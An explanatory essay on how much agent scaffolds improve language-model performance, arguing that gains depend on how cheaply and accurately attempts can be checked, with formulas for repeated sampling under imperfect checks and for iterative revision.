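# Verifiability and how much agent scaffolds add to AI performance

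## Scaffolds, scores and what makes a task verifiable

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it "answers one prompt and stops", according to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). An agent scaffold is the software around the model that lets it run commands, read files, see the results, try again and choose what to submit. A model working inside a scaffold is an agent, and almost every AI product that writes software or does research on the web is one.

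Scaffolds raise scores a great deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others. One explanation is verifiability, meaning that scaffolds add most where a machine can check an attempt easily and reliably, as a compiler or a proof checker does, and add little where the check needs a laboratory, a physical trial or an expert. This matters when using the progress of coding agents to forecast progress in medicine or chemistry, because part of the progress in coding may come from checks that those fields lack.

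"Harness" usually means the same thing as "scaffold". Hugging Face's glossary uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, but it also notes a broader use of "harness" for everything except the model. The broader sense suits measurement better because a benchmark score reflects the combined effect of the loop and the instructions.

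### One bug, step by step

Suppose a Python project has a function that turns strings such as "1h30m" into minutes, and a user reports that it returns 60 for that string instead of 90. The scaffold puts the report into the model's prompt along with a list of tools. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold of this kind for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, with tools for searching, reading and editing files and running any terminal command. The model's first reply is a request to search the code for the function's name. The scaffold runs the search and adds the output to the conversation. The model then requests the file containing the function, finds that the function ignores everything after the hours, and sends an edit.

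In Fan and colleagues' scaffold, each edit to a Python file triggers a fast automatic check for syntax errors, undefined names and unused imports, and the scaffold returns the findings with the result of the edit. If the model has misspelled a variable, it can correct the spelling before it uses a turn to run the tests. When it runs them, "1h30m" now gives 90, but "45m" crashes the function because the new code requires every string to contain hours. The scaffold adds the error message and its line number to the conversation. The model then makes the hours optional, the tests pass, and the model submits its change as a patch.

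The model wrote two faulty versions on the way. Had it answered once and stopped, the first of them would have been its answer.

Scaffold software can be very simple. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes mini-swe-agent, in which the model issues one terminal command at a time and the program appends the command and its result to the conversation, until the agent submits a patch. Researchers call this alternation of reasoning, action and observation a ReAct loop. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness more formally, as three procedures. The first selects the model's input, the second carries out the model's actions, updates the state of the task and includes any output checks, and the third determines when to stop. The model and harness together make up the agent. The task's oracle is separate from the agent and scores the finished run between 0 and 1.

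### What the gain is measured against

The scaffold gain is the difference between two scores on the same tasks. For a model *m*, a scaffold *h* and a baseline *b*,

gain = score(*m*, *h*) − score(*m*, *b*).

The term *b* is awkward because researchers use very different baselines, and readers can infer little about the gain over one baseline from the gain over another.

The baseline that most favors scaffolds is the bare model answering once. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) compares GPT-5.4-mini with and without scaffolds on 3,900 items. The best scaffold corrected 1,717 wrong answers and made 105 right answers wrong, a net gain of about 41 points. The highest gains came only when a stronger model wrote the scaffold. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote its own, the gain was 17 to 22 points, so some of the 41 may come from the stronger model's knowledge, passed on through the scaffold. Gains over a bare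 model are not always large. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% by reasoning alone and 64.7% with web search, code execution and other tools, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web summary of the results.

A stricter baseline is a minimal loop with a command line. The maintainers of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source Python projects, run every model in mini-SWE-agent with only a terminal, to compare models on equal terms. Comparing an elaborate scaffold with this baseline measures only what it adds to the ability to run code and read the errors. That can be very little. Fan and colleagues found that purpose-built tools helped models with a weak command of the terminal, while stronger models worked effectively with the terminal alone and at lower cost. The stronger models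 still benefit from scaffolding, because the minimal loop is itself a scaffold and lets the agent run code and read the errors, which is its most useful check.

Scaffolds add more over a simple loop on general-assistant tasks. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the best scaffold beat the worst, a standard ReAct loop, by 28 points after Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect, and by 14 points with the failed runs counted as wrong. The ReAct loop also had somewhat different tools from the other two scaffolds, so the gap is not purely due to how the scaffolds organised the work.

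Switching from one scaffold to another can raise one model's score and lower another's. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Claude Opus 5 scored 57.1% in OpenHands, 49.2% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, and 30.2% in a lean scaffold called PI. OpenHands therefore beat Claude Code by about 8 points and PI by about 27. GPT-6 Astra, however, scored about 11 points lower in OpenHands (49.2%) than in PI (60.3%). Some scaffolds also make a model perform worse than it does without them. *LOCA-bench* (2026) reports this for Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's agent framework, probably because it launched helper agents without the tools they needed and filled its context with useless material.

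A reported gain of four or five points on the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked part of SWE-bench, could also easily be noise. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) finds that the same model's scores there typically span 15.6 points across different scaffolds and 5.4 points across repeat submissions in the same scaffold, though only five pairings of model and scaffold had repeats.

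### The check and the grader

A check is any signal of an attempt's quality that the agent or its scaffold can use while the agent is still working. In the bug fix above, the automatic inspection and the project's tests were checks. A grader is the procedure that gives the final benchmark score. The two are easy to confuse because both are often test suites, but only a check can help the agent.

In some problems, the score that guides the search is also the final result, so a candidate that scores well is a good solution. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms and constructions by proposing candidates and scoring them, has worked on problems of this kind. One is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, where a program can confirm that the small hexagons fit and measure the large one.

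On SWE-bench, by contrast, an agent succeeds when its patch passes the project's hidden tests (Bulut, 2026, *Model or Scaffold?*). The agent can run any tests it finds in the project and write more of its own, but it cannot run the hidden ones, so a patch can pass every test available to the agent and still fail. Li and colleagues saw the same kind of failure on Terminal-Bench 4, where many unsuccessful runs went wrong at the very end because the agent took its own check as proof that the task was done.

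An evaluator can also choose to give the agent the grader's verdict. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let agents submit many answers to each task. In one condition, the agent received a message saying whether each answer was correct, which is known as oracle feedback. In the other, it learned only that the system had saved its answer. The conditions used the same model, task and grader and differed only in this feedback. A reliable automatic grader therefore does not guarantee that a benchmark's tasks are verifiable for the agent.

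### Verifiability in training and at run time

Verifiability is how cheaply, quickly and accurately someone or something can check an attempt at a task. The best-known account of why it matters comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Wei starts from the fact that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to verify. Other tasks run the other way: anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, and it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people. Verifier's law is Wei's claim that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and the essay breaks verifiability into five properties:

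- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
- Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
- Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* has a shorter list. The environment must be resettable, so the AI can start a new attempt; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automated process can score each one. Wei's list covers most of this but not resetting, which matters for agents outside a sandbox because an agent that has emailed a customer or used up a sample cannot start again, however good the check on its work.

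Both writers are mainly concerned with training, in which a developer sets a model many tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts its weights towards whatever scored well. The check is used during training and the improvement stays in the weights, so the trained model is better even when it answers once with no scaffold. A scaffold, by contrast, is added to a finished model whose weights no longer change. The check has to be available for the particular task while the agent is working on it, and the benefit ends when the task does.

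A check that works for training can be useless to a scaffold, as one of Wei's own examples shows. Wei points out that checking an answer to a competition mathematics problem is trivial with the answer key. A developer can use that key to train a model, but an agent facing a new problem doesn't have one. Conversely, a laboratory test that costs a few hundred dollars is too expensive for large-scale training, but a chemist who has to choose one compound might let an agent order five such tests. Successful training may even shrink the gain from a scaffold, because a model that has practised on checkable tasks until it is usually right first time makes few errors for a scaffold to fix. Verifier's law could therefore be true even if the claim about scaffolds is false.

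A point that the policy researcher Helen Toner makes in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* connects them. Most of Toner's essay is about training, where automatic grading makes the number of attempts depend on computing power rather than on how many human graders a company can pay. But automatic grading, Toner adds, also strengthens "inference scaling", which means using more computation on a question after training is over. If software can grade candidate answers, a scaffold can have the model attempt the problem many times and keep the best answer.

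Toner's example is weaker than the argument it illustrates. OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a well-known set of abstract puzzles, after making 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and choosing among them by a method OpenAI did not disclose. The result suggests that choosing among many attempts can improve scores, but it is unknown whether anything like an automatic grader made the choice.

### From proof checkers to expert opinion

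Checks differ in what they cost, how long they take and what kinds of mistakes they miss. The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Check | Cost and delay for one attempt | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Computer time, seconds to hours | Accepts a valid proof of a statement that does not capture what the mathematician meant |
| Compiler | Almost free, seconds | Accepts any well-formed program, including one that does the wrong thing |
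| Test suite | Computer time, seconds to hours | Misses faults in cases that no test covers; sometimes rejects a correct but unexpected solution |
| Simulator | Computer time, minutes to days | Misleads wherever the simulation departs from reality |
| Laboratory assay | Materials and staff, days to weeks | Measurement noise; often measures a stand-in for the property of interest |
| Clinical trial | Very large sums, years | Chance results; future patients may differ from those in the trial |
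| Expert opinion | A scarce person's time, minutes to weeks | Experts disagree, and can prefer what merely looks right |

The table runs roughly from cheap to expensive checks, but accuracy does not fall steadily down the list. Compiling a program is the cheapest check and provides almost no evidence that the program does its job. A clinical trial is slow and expensive, but it shows whether a drug works more reliably than any quicker substitute. Expert opinion comes last, even though it costs far less than a trial, because its errors are the hardest to estimate. It is also often the only check available. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a similar trade-off among graders: code is fast, cheap and reproducible but can reject valid answers in an unexpected form, while human experts are the gold standard but are slow and expensive. A language model acting as judge is more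 flexible than code and cheaper than a person, but Toner warns that nothing guarantees its verdict reflects what people care about.

Scaffolds often combine checks and run those that take little compute first, which is why Fan and colleagues' scaffold checks an edit's syntax before the agent runs any tests.

Verifiability depends on both the task and the checks available for it, and it varies a good deal within any one profession. A programmer can test in a fraction of a second whether a function returns 90 for the input "1h30m", but whether the same code will be easy to maintain in three years is a matter of opinion. In Anthropic's example from research work, a company's revenue for one quarter has an exact answer, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a market survey is comprehensive. A task with a definite answer can still be hard to check. Toner's example is a proposed route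 for making a chemical, which either works or doesn't, but finding out takes an experiment. A poem written to fit strict constraints has no single right answer, yet is easy to check against them. Verifiability can also change over time, since a thorough set of tests makes every later attempt at the task easier to check.

### A thesis that could turn out false

The claim that scaffolds help where tasks are verifiable is too loose to test, because anyone can call a task verifiable after a scaffold has helped with it. A sharper version fixes one model, one baseline and one budget, and compares tasks on which the baseline does about equally well. The thesis is then that scaffolds add more when the check the agent can use while it works is faster, more accurate and less resource-intensive, and that they add little where no such check exists. Researchers have to rate the check before they look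 at the gain.

If scaffolds turned out to add as much to legal memos as to computer programs under those conditions, the thesis would be wrong. It would also be wrong, though less obviously, if an agent that could read and edit code but not run it did almost as well as one that could run it. This is a real possibility because scaffolds do more than check work. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides what a scaffold does into observation, context, control, action, stored state and verification, and only the last of these is mainly about checking. Web search, for example, can raise an exam score by supplying facts the model lacked, and even a large gain of this kind would not depend on verifiability. McFadyen and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, offer a broader version of the thesis that counts tool use alongside search, revision and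 self-verification, which makes it harder to refute.

Benchmarks differ in how much the choice of scaffold matters, but this alone gives the thesis little support. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how closely different scaffolds agree in their ranking of the same models, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Its estimate is 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the computations of published papers, and 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, where they carry out tasks on websites, though the uncertainty range for the latter runs from almost 0 to 0.58. These estimates don't measure how much a scaffold adds, since one that added thirty points to every model would leave the ranking unchanged and still score 1. Evidence for or against the thesis has to come from the size of the gain, preferably in experiments that change the check and keep the rest of the scaffold the same.

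## Choosing among many attempts: how an imperfect check caps the gain

The simplest scaffold that uses a check has the model attempt a task several times from scratch, runs the check on each attempt and submits one that passes. Researchers call this repeated sampling, resampling or best-of-*N*. The scaffold has no web search and gives the model no feedback for revising failed attempts, so almost all of its gain over a single answer comes from the check. A little algebra is enough to calculate that gain.

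### The success formula

Suppose a model makes *N* independent attempts at a task, each with probability *p* of being right. The check accepts a right attempt with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*, the false accept rate. A perfect check would have *t* = 1 and *f* = 0. The scaffold picks at random among the attempts that pass. If none passes, it submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

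An attempt is both right and accepted with probability *a* = *tp*. Wrong attempts turn up with probability 1 − *p*, and a share *f* of them get through, so the chance that the check accepts an attempt, rightly or wrongly, is *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*). The check rejects all *N* attempts with probability (1 − *s*)^*N*, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*. Whatever passes is right with probability *a*/*s*, however many others passed with it. Multiplying the two gives the chance of submitting a right answer:

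S(*N*) = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves this as the one-model case of a more general formula. Taking the first attempt that passes succeeds exactly as often as picking at random among those that pass, so a scaffold can stop at the first pass. On a set of competitive programming problems, stopping early saved 5 to 25% of the budget.

As *N* grows, the right-hand factor approaches 1 and success approaches *a*/*s*, the precision ceiling. More attempts raise the chance that at least one passes the check, but not the chance that a passing attempt is right. By contrast, coverage, the chance that at least one of the *N* attempts is right, equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* and approaches 100% on any task the model can solve at all.

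Dividing through by *a* shows what the ceiling depends on:

*a*/*s* = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*f*/*t*)).

The ceiling depends on the check only through the ratio *f*/*t*. If the check accepts right and wrong attempts equally often, the ceiling is *p*, and the scaffold does no better than a single attempt. If the check never accepts a wrong attempt, the ceiling is 100% even when it rejects half of the right ones, because further attempts make up for the rejections.

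### A worked example

Suppose 20% of the model's attempts are correct and the check accepts 95% of those. The table shows the chance of success at four false accept rates.

| False accept rate | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 47% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 45% | 77% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 30% | 32% | 32% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A bare model that answers once scores 20%. Making ten attempts and selecting one with a check adds 68 points if the check accepts no wrong attempts, 57 points if it accepts one wrong attempt in twenty, and 12 points if it accepts half of them. In the last case, three attempts are enough for nearly all of the gain.

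With a single attempt, the check slightly lowers the success rate, because it can only change the result by rejecting a right answer. The drop was larger on SWE-bench Verified, where Iyengar found that passing one patch per issue through a language-model reviewer cut the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, since the agent had no second patch to submit.

False accepts do little harm when the budget is small. Compared with a check that never accepts a wrong attempt, an imperfect one loses at most *N* × *f*. For three attempts at *f* = 0.05, that bound is 15 points, but the actual loss in the table is 2. The ceiling limits the gain only when the budget is large.

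Speed and cost matter because they limit *N*. In this example, a check that makes no false accepts but is so expensive that the scaffold can use it only twice gives a success rate of 34%. A free check with *f* = 0.5 gives 32%, no matter how often the scaffold runs it.

The same check does much worse on harder tasks. If the model is right on only 2% of attempts, wrong attempts outnumber right ones by 49 to 1, and the ceiling at *f* = 0.05 falls from 83% to 28%. Getting it back to 83% would take a false accept rate of about 0.4%. The ceiling is therefore lowest on tasks the model rarely solves, where many attempts would be most useful.

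### Right answers that no one can pick out

Most measurements of repeated sampling come from models released in 2024 or earlier, which current models far outperform. The algebra holds for any model, but *p*, *t* and *f* have to be measured again for each new one.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to the method. It tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct in an open-source scaffold on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. The model solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. But an issue counted as solved if any of the 250 patches passed the benchmark's own tests, which an agent normally cannot run. So 56% is the coverage, and an agent would reach it only with oracle feedback or an equally good check.

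Even those tests were sometimes wrong. For 11.3% of the issues, they gave inconsistent results on the same patch, and they occasionally rejected the reference solution. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected programs that the dataset itself lists as correct. Some of the problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one. Rejecting correct programs lowers *t*, so more attempts are needed, but it doesn't lower the ceiling much unless the tests reject every correct program the model is likely to write.

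On mathematics problems, most of the gain from extra attempts was lost when an answer had to be chosen without a mechanical check. MATH is a collection of competition-style problems, each with a definite final answer but no tool to confirm it. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 attempts per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. They then tried three ways of choosing an answer: the most common one, the one a separate scoring model rated highest, and a vote weighted by those ratings. Over the same range of attempts, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%.

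Iyengar reanalyzed these attempts and found that majority voting stays near 43% while coverage reaches 98%. The formula doesn't apply directly to voting, which has no accept or reject step. Voting stalls because the answers that raise coverage from 83% to 98% are too rare to win a vote, appearing in perhaps one attempt in a thousand.

Brown and colleagues read 105 written solutions that reached the right answer to school-level word problems, and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them. This suggests that, at least on easier problems, most right answers were not luck, and a better check would have had sound solutions to select.

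Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average problem in this set on 27% of attempts, so voting, at 43%, still adds about 16 points without any outside check. A perfect check would add about 71. The claim that scaffolds add little where no check exists is therefore too strong for tasks with a short final answer on which attempts can agree. It is more plausible for essays or large programs, where no two attempts are the same and there are no matching answers to count.

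### Wrong programs that pass

Programs do have a mechanical check, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how much its errors matter. HumanEval and MBPP are two older benchmarks of short Python functions, each with a few tests per task. Other researchers had extended them into HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have far more thorough tests. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the check and the extended ones to judge whether a program was correct. They sampled each model at least 200 times per task on HumanEval+ and 50 times on MBPP+, then counted how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones.

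In one task, the function had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also rounded every number down to an integer. The original tests used only integers, so the program passed.

Among programs that passed the tests, a larger share of the weaker models' programs were wrong. If a weak model's ceiling *a*/*s* is below a strong model's single-attempt success rate *p*, the weak model can't catch up with any number of attempts. Many of the tested models were in that position relative to GPT-4o. The effect came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests. This fits the claim about verifiability, because the effect varied with the quality of the tests within a single kind of work.

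Iyengar later replicated part of this on HumanEval+ with 17 models and seemed to find the reverse. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The same ordering appeared on MBPP+ and CodeContests.

The two results are compatible because they have different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, 1 − *a*/*s*, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed, *f*. Suppose, for illustration, that the weak model is right on 10% of attempts and the strong one on 90%, and that the tests never reject a right program. With the false accept rates above, 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's wrong programs pass the tests far more often, but it writes far fewer of them. Presumably a weak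 model's wrong program tends to fail outright, while a strong model's fails on some unusual input that the tests don't try.

These false accept rates complicate the thesis, which compares tasks on which the baseline does about equally well. If the rates also held on tasks that each model gets right 20% of the time, the ceiling with the same tests would be 94% for Vicuna-7B and 45% for GPT-4o. The rates may well be different on tasks that hard. But a task's verifiability can change as models improve, because a test suite that catches nearly all of one model's errors can miss a third of a better model's.

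When a check gives a score, adjusting the pass mark for each model can fix this problem. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models, which are trained to rate answers. At a fixed pass mark, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often than the weaker model's under 16 of the 19. When Iyengar reset the pass mark so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9, about what chance would give. This fix isn't available for tests that a program either passes or fails, because they have no pass mark to adjust.

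### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The formula describes one task, so putting a benchmark's average success rate into it gives forecasts that are much too high, because most benchmarks mix tasks the model nearly always solves with tasks it almost never does. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 27% average on MATH would imply a coverage of 96% after ten attempts if every problem were equally hard. Iyengar obtained 61% from the success rates on individual problems, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

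Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how failure rates fall with repeated attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which shrinks exponentially as *k* grows. The average failure rate across a benchmark shrinks only as a power law, roughly in proportion to *k*^−*b*, where *b* depends on how many problems have a success rate close to zero. For example, if a benchmark's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems unsolved after *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1), so ten attempts leave one in eleven unsolved. If every problem instead had the average success rate of 50%, ten attempts would leave about one in a thousand unsolved. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed both patterns on 128 MATH problems with an older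 family of models.

In the worked example, this takes away much of the gain. Suppose the average stays at 20%, but the model is right 38% of the time on half the tasks and 2% of the time on the other half. After ten attempts, success falls from 88% to 58% with no false accepts, from 77% to 53% at *f* = 0.05, and from 32% to 29% at *f* = 0.5. The advantage of the perfect check over the poor one shrinks from 56 points to 29, because on the hard half the model seldom produces a right attempt for any check to find.

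Unequal difficulty also explains why more attempts can do harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for submitting a correct program, nothing for submitting none, and a penalty for submitting a wrong one that had passed the tests, and they ignored the cost of computing. When the penalty was four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

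Stroebl and colleagues show the mechanism with a simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes is right 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one. Because wrong programs are more common on hard tasks, one rejection lowers the probability that the task is easy from 58% to 17%, and a second lowers it to 3%. If an accepted program gains a point when it is right and loses a point when it is wrong, the third attempt is more likely to lose a point than to gain one. Some models, including the Code Llama family, got worse more gradually, and for them the best number of attempts was considerably higher when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain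 the difference.

Human graders have since found the same pattern in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped problems by how many attempts it took before some solutions passed an automatic check and others failed. Experts then reviewed solutions that had passed and rejected 28% where two attempts had been enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Rao and colleagues attributed much of this to lucky guesses, where flawed reasoning reaches the right answer. They were studying how to choose training data, but a scaffold that keeps trying until something passes runs the same risk. The number of attempts is evidence about whether a passing solution is sound, and a scaffold could use it to decide when to give up.

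However, when many tasks share a single budget, false accepts can increase the number solved, according to *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), because they stop the scaffold from making more attempts at problems it was unlikely to solve anyway. The drawback is that it submits wrong answers to those problems.

### Errors that attempts and checks have in common

Because hard problems cause so much of the trouble, one approach is to vary the attempts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) noted in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* that answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. They added a different piece of problem-solving advice to each prompt, which raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage on MBPP from 82% to 90% after 100 attempts. Adding grammatical nonsense didn't raise coverage in this way, so the advice has to be relevant. The advice didn't help when a majority vote chose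 the answer, presumably because the extra right answers were too rare to win the vote.

Adding a second model helps less when both models tend to fail on the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems have a correlation of 0.80. Splitting the budget between them would add 5 points if they failed independently, but Iyengar measured a gain of 1.6. Among coding agents, all 175 systems with available results failed on the same 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

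Different checks can also make the same mistakes, and this matters most when the checks are language models. Iyengar used verdicts from eight such judges on answers to MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of the eight judges. One reason, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), is that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake itself.

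The ceiling depends on *f*/*t*, so a majority vote of judges raises it only if it lowers *f* relative to *t*. On MATH-500, going from one judge call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it raised the acceptance of wrong ones proportionally more, from 50.7% to 53.4%, and success hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and accepted slightly more right ones, which raised success by 1.2 points with 4 attempts and 4.8 points with 64.

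Newer judges are more accurate, but their mistakes overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation. The three frontier judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and a panel of ten smaller open models is equivalent to 3.5. Using judges from different companies made almost no difference.

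Many scaffolds submit the highest-scoring attempt instead of setting a pass mark. Their accuracy is then capped by the share of right answers among the top scores, which can be higher or lower than the share among all the attempts a pass mark would accept. Iyengar tried a score that combines many weak checks. It reached 86 to 93% on MATH-500, against about 81% for the judges, but on GPQA it reached about 43%, below the 46 to 49% from a single judge call. Neither method is reliably better, so the only way to choose between them is to try both on tasks with known answers.

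### How far extra attempts can replace a better model

In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much extra computation at run time could make up for less computation in training, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their figures. When answers are easy to check, repeated sampling could reduce training computation by up to a factor of 1,000 without hurting performance, if the model used a million times more computation on each task. When answers are hard to check, training computation could fall by at most a factor of 10, and run-time computation would have to rise by a factor of about 28.

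The exchange rate is worse when checks take little compute, at two orders of magnitude for each one saved, compared with 1.45 when checks take a lot. But the trade can continue much further with the less demanding checks. The precision ceiling affects accuracy in a similar way, since extra attempts keep helping for longer when a check has few false accepts. The estimates predate today's reasoning models and cover compute more than error, so the particular numbers deserve little weight now.

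*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines a different use of run-time computation, in which a model reasons at greater length before answering. It estimates that on the hardest part of GPQA, about 1.4 orders of magnitude of run-time computation replace one order of magnitude of training computation. The token counts behind that estimate, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude. With either figure, performance levels off beyond a certain length of reasoning, even though no outside check is choosing among the answers. A plateau in a benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the check is at fault, since extra computation can stop helping for reasons unrelated to false accepts.

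## Revising an attempt: what feedback adds beyond asking the model to look again

Repeated sampling throws away every attempt that fails the check. A scaffold can instead give the failed attempt back to the model, along with what the check found, and ask for a better version. In the bug fix described earlier, the crash on "45m" came with an error message and a line number, and the model needed only one more edit. Unlike repeated sampling, revision also carries the risk that the model will change an answer that was already right.

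### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

An agent that revises its work has to notice that something is wrong, find out where, fix it, and stop once the work is right. It can succeed at one of these and fail at the next. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes an agent searching for a flight on an airline's website. The agent selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at its third step and typed "SEA" there at the fourth. It recognized the mistake one step later, but did not reopen the site and resume the search until the eighth step.

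An agent that receives only "fail" learns that there is an error somewhere, and in a thousand-line program it still has to find the faulty line. If it receives a compiler message that cites line 212 and an undefined variable, it also learns where the error is and roughly what kind it is, and it may only need to correct one word. A failed test falls between the two, because it identifies an input that gives the wrong result but not the line responsible.

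Earlier models had more trouble finding their mistakes than correcting them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two abilities separately. The models were poor at finding mistakes in a chain of reasoning, even in objective and unambiguous cases, but when the researchers told them where the mistake was, performance improved across five reasoning tasks. Programming errors follow a similar pattern. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), models often quickly fixed syntax errors and crashes, which usually come with a line number, while logic errors persisted. Logic errors may also be harder to fix once found, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference is due to location.

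Feedback that only marks an attempt as right or wrong can still help a lot. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) found that a sound outside verifier greatly improved results on reasoning and planning problems, even without a detailed critique. The model can keep trying until an attempt passes, which is close to repeated sampling.

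### An illustrative model of repeated revision

A simple model shows how repairs and new mistakes add up. Let *x* be the share of tasks on which the current answer is right. In each round of revision, the model repairs a share *r* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *d* of the right ones. The share that is right after the round is

*x*′ = *x*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *x*)*r*.

The numbers below are made up, with a repair rate of 0.20 throughout.

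| Start | Spoiling rate *d* | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 62.0% | 63.4% | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| 60% | 0 | 68.0% | 74.4% | 79.5% | 100% |
| 75% | 0.10 | 72.5% | 70.8% | 69.5% | 66.7% |

A dependable check can bring *d* down to zero, because the scaffold then triggers a revision only when the answer is wrong. After three rounds, accuracy is 80% with the check and 64% without it. Without the check, a model that starts at 75% gets worse, even though it corrects wrong answers at twice the rate it spoils right ones.

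The limit is *r*/(*r* + *d*), whatever the starting point. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equation and solved it. If *L* is the limit and *x*₀ the starting share, the share after *t* rounds is

*x*ₜ = *L* − (1 − *r* − *d*)^*t* × (*L* − *x*₀).

They estimated both rates from one round and used them to predict the next few. The predictions closely matched five rounds of real revisions by models that are now old. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, accuracy still converged to the same value.

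Revision improves the score only if the repair rate *r* is greater than *d* × *x*/(1 − *x*), where *d* is the spoiling rate and *x* is the starting accuracy. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this requirement grows quickly as accuracy rises. At a starting accuracy of 75%, the repair rate has to be more than three times the spoiling rate, and at 95% more than nineteen times. Unaided revision therefore becomes harder to justify as models improve, even if neither rate changes.

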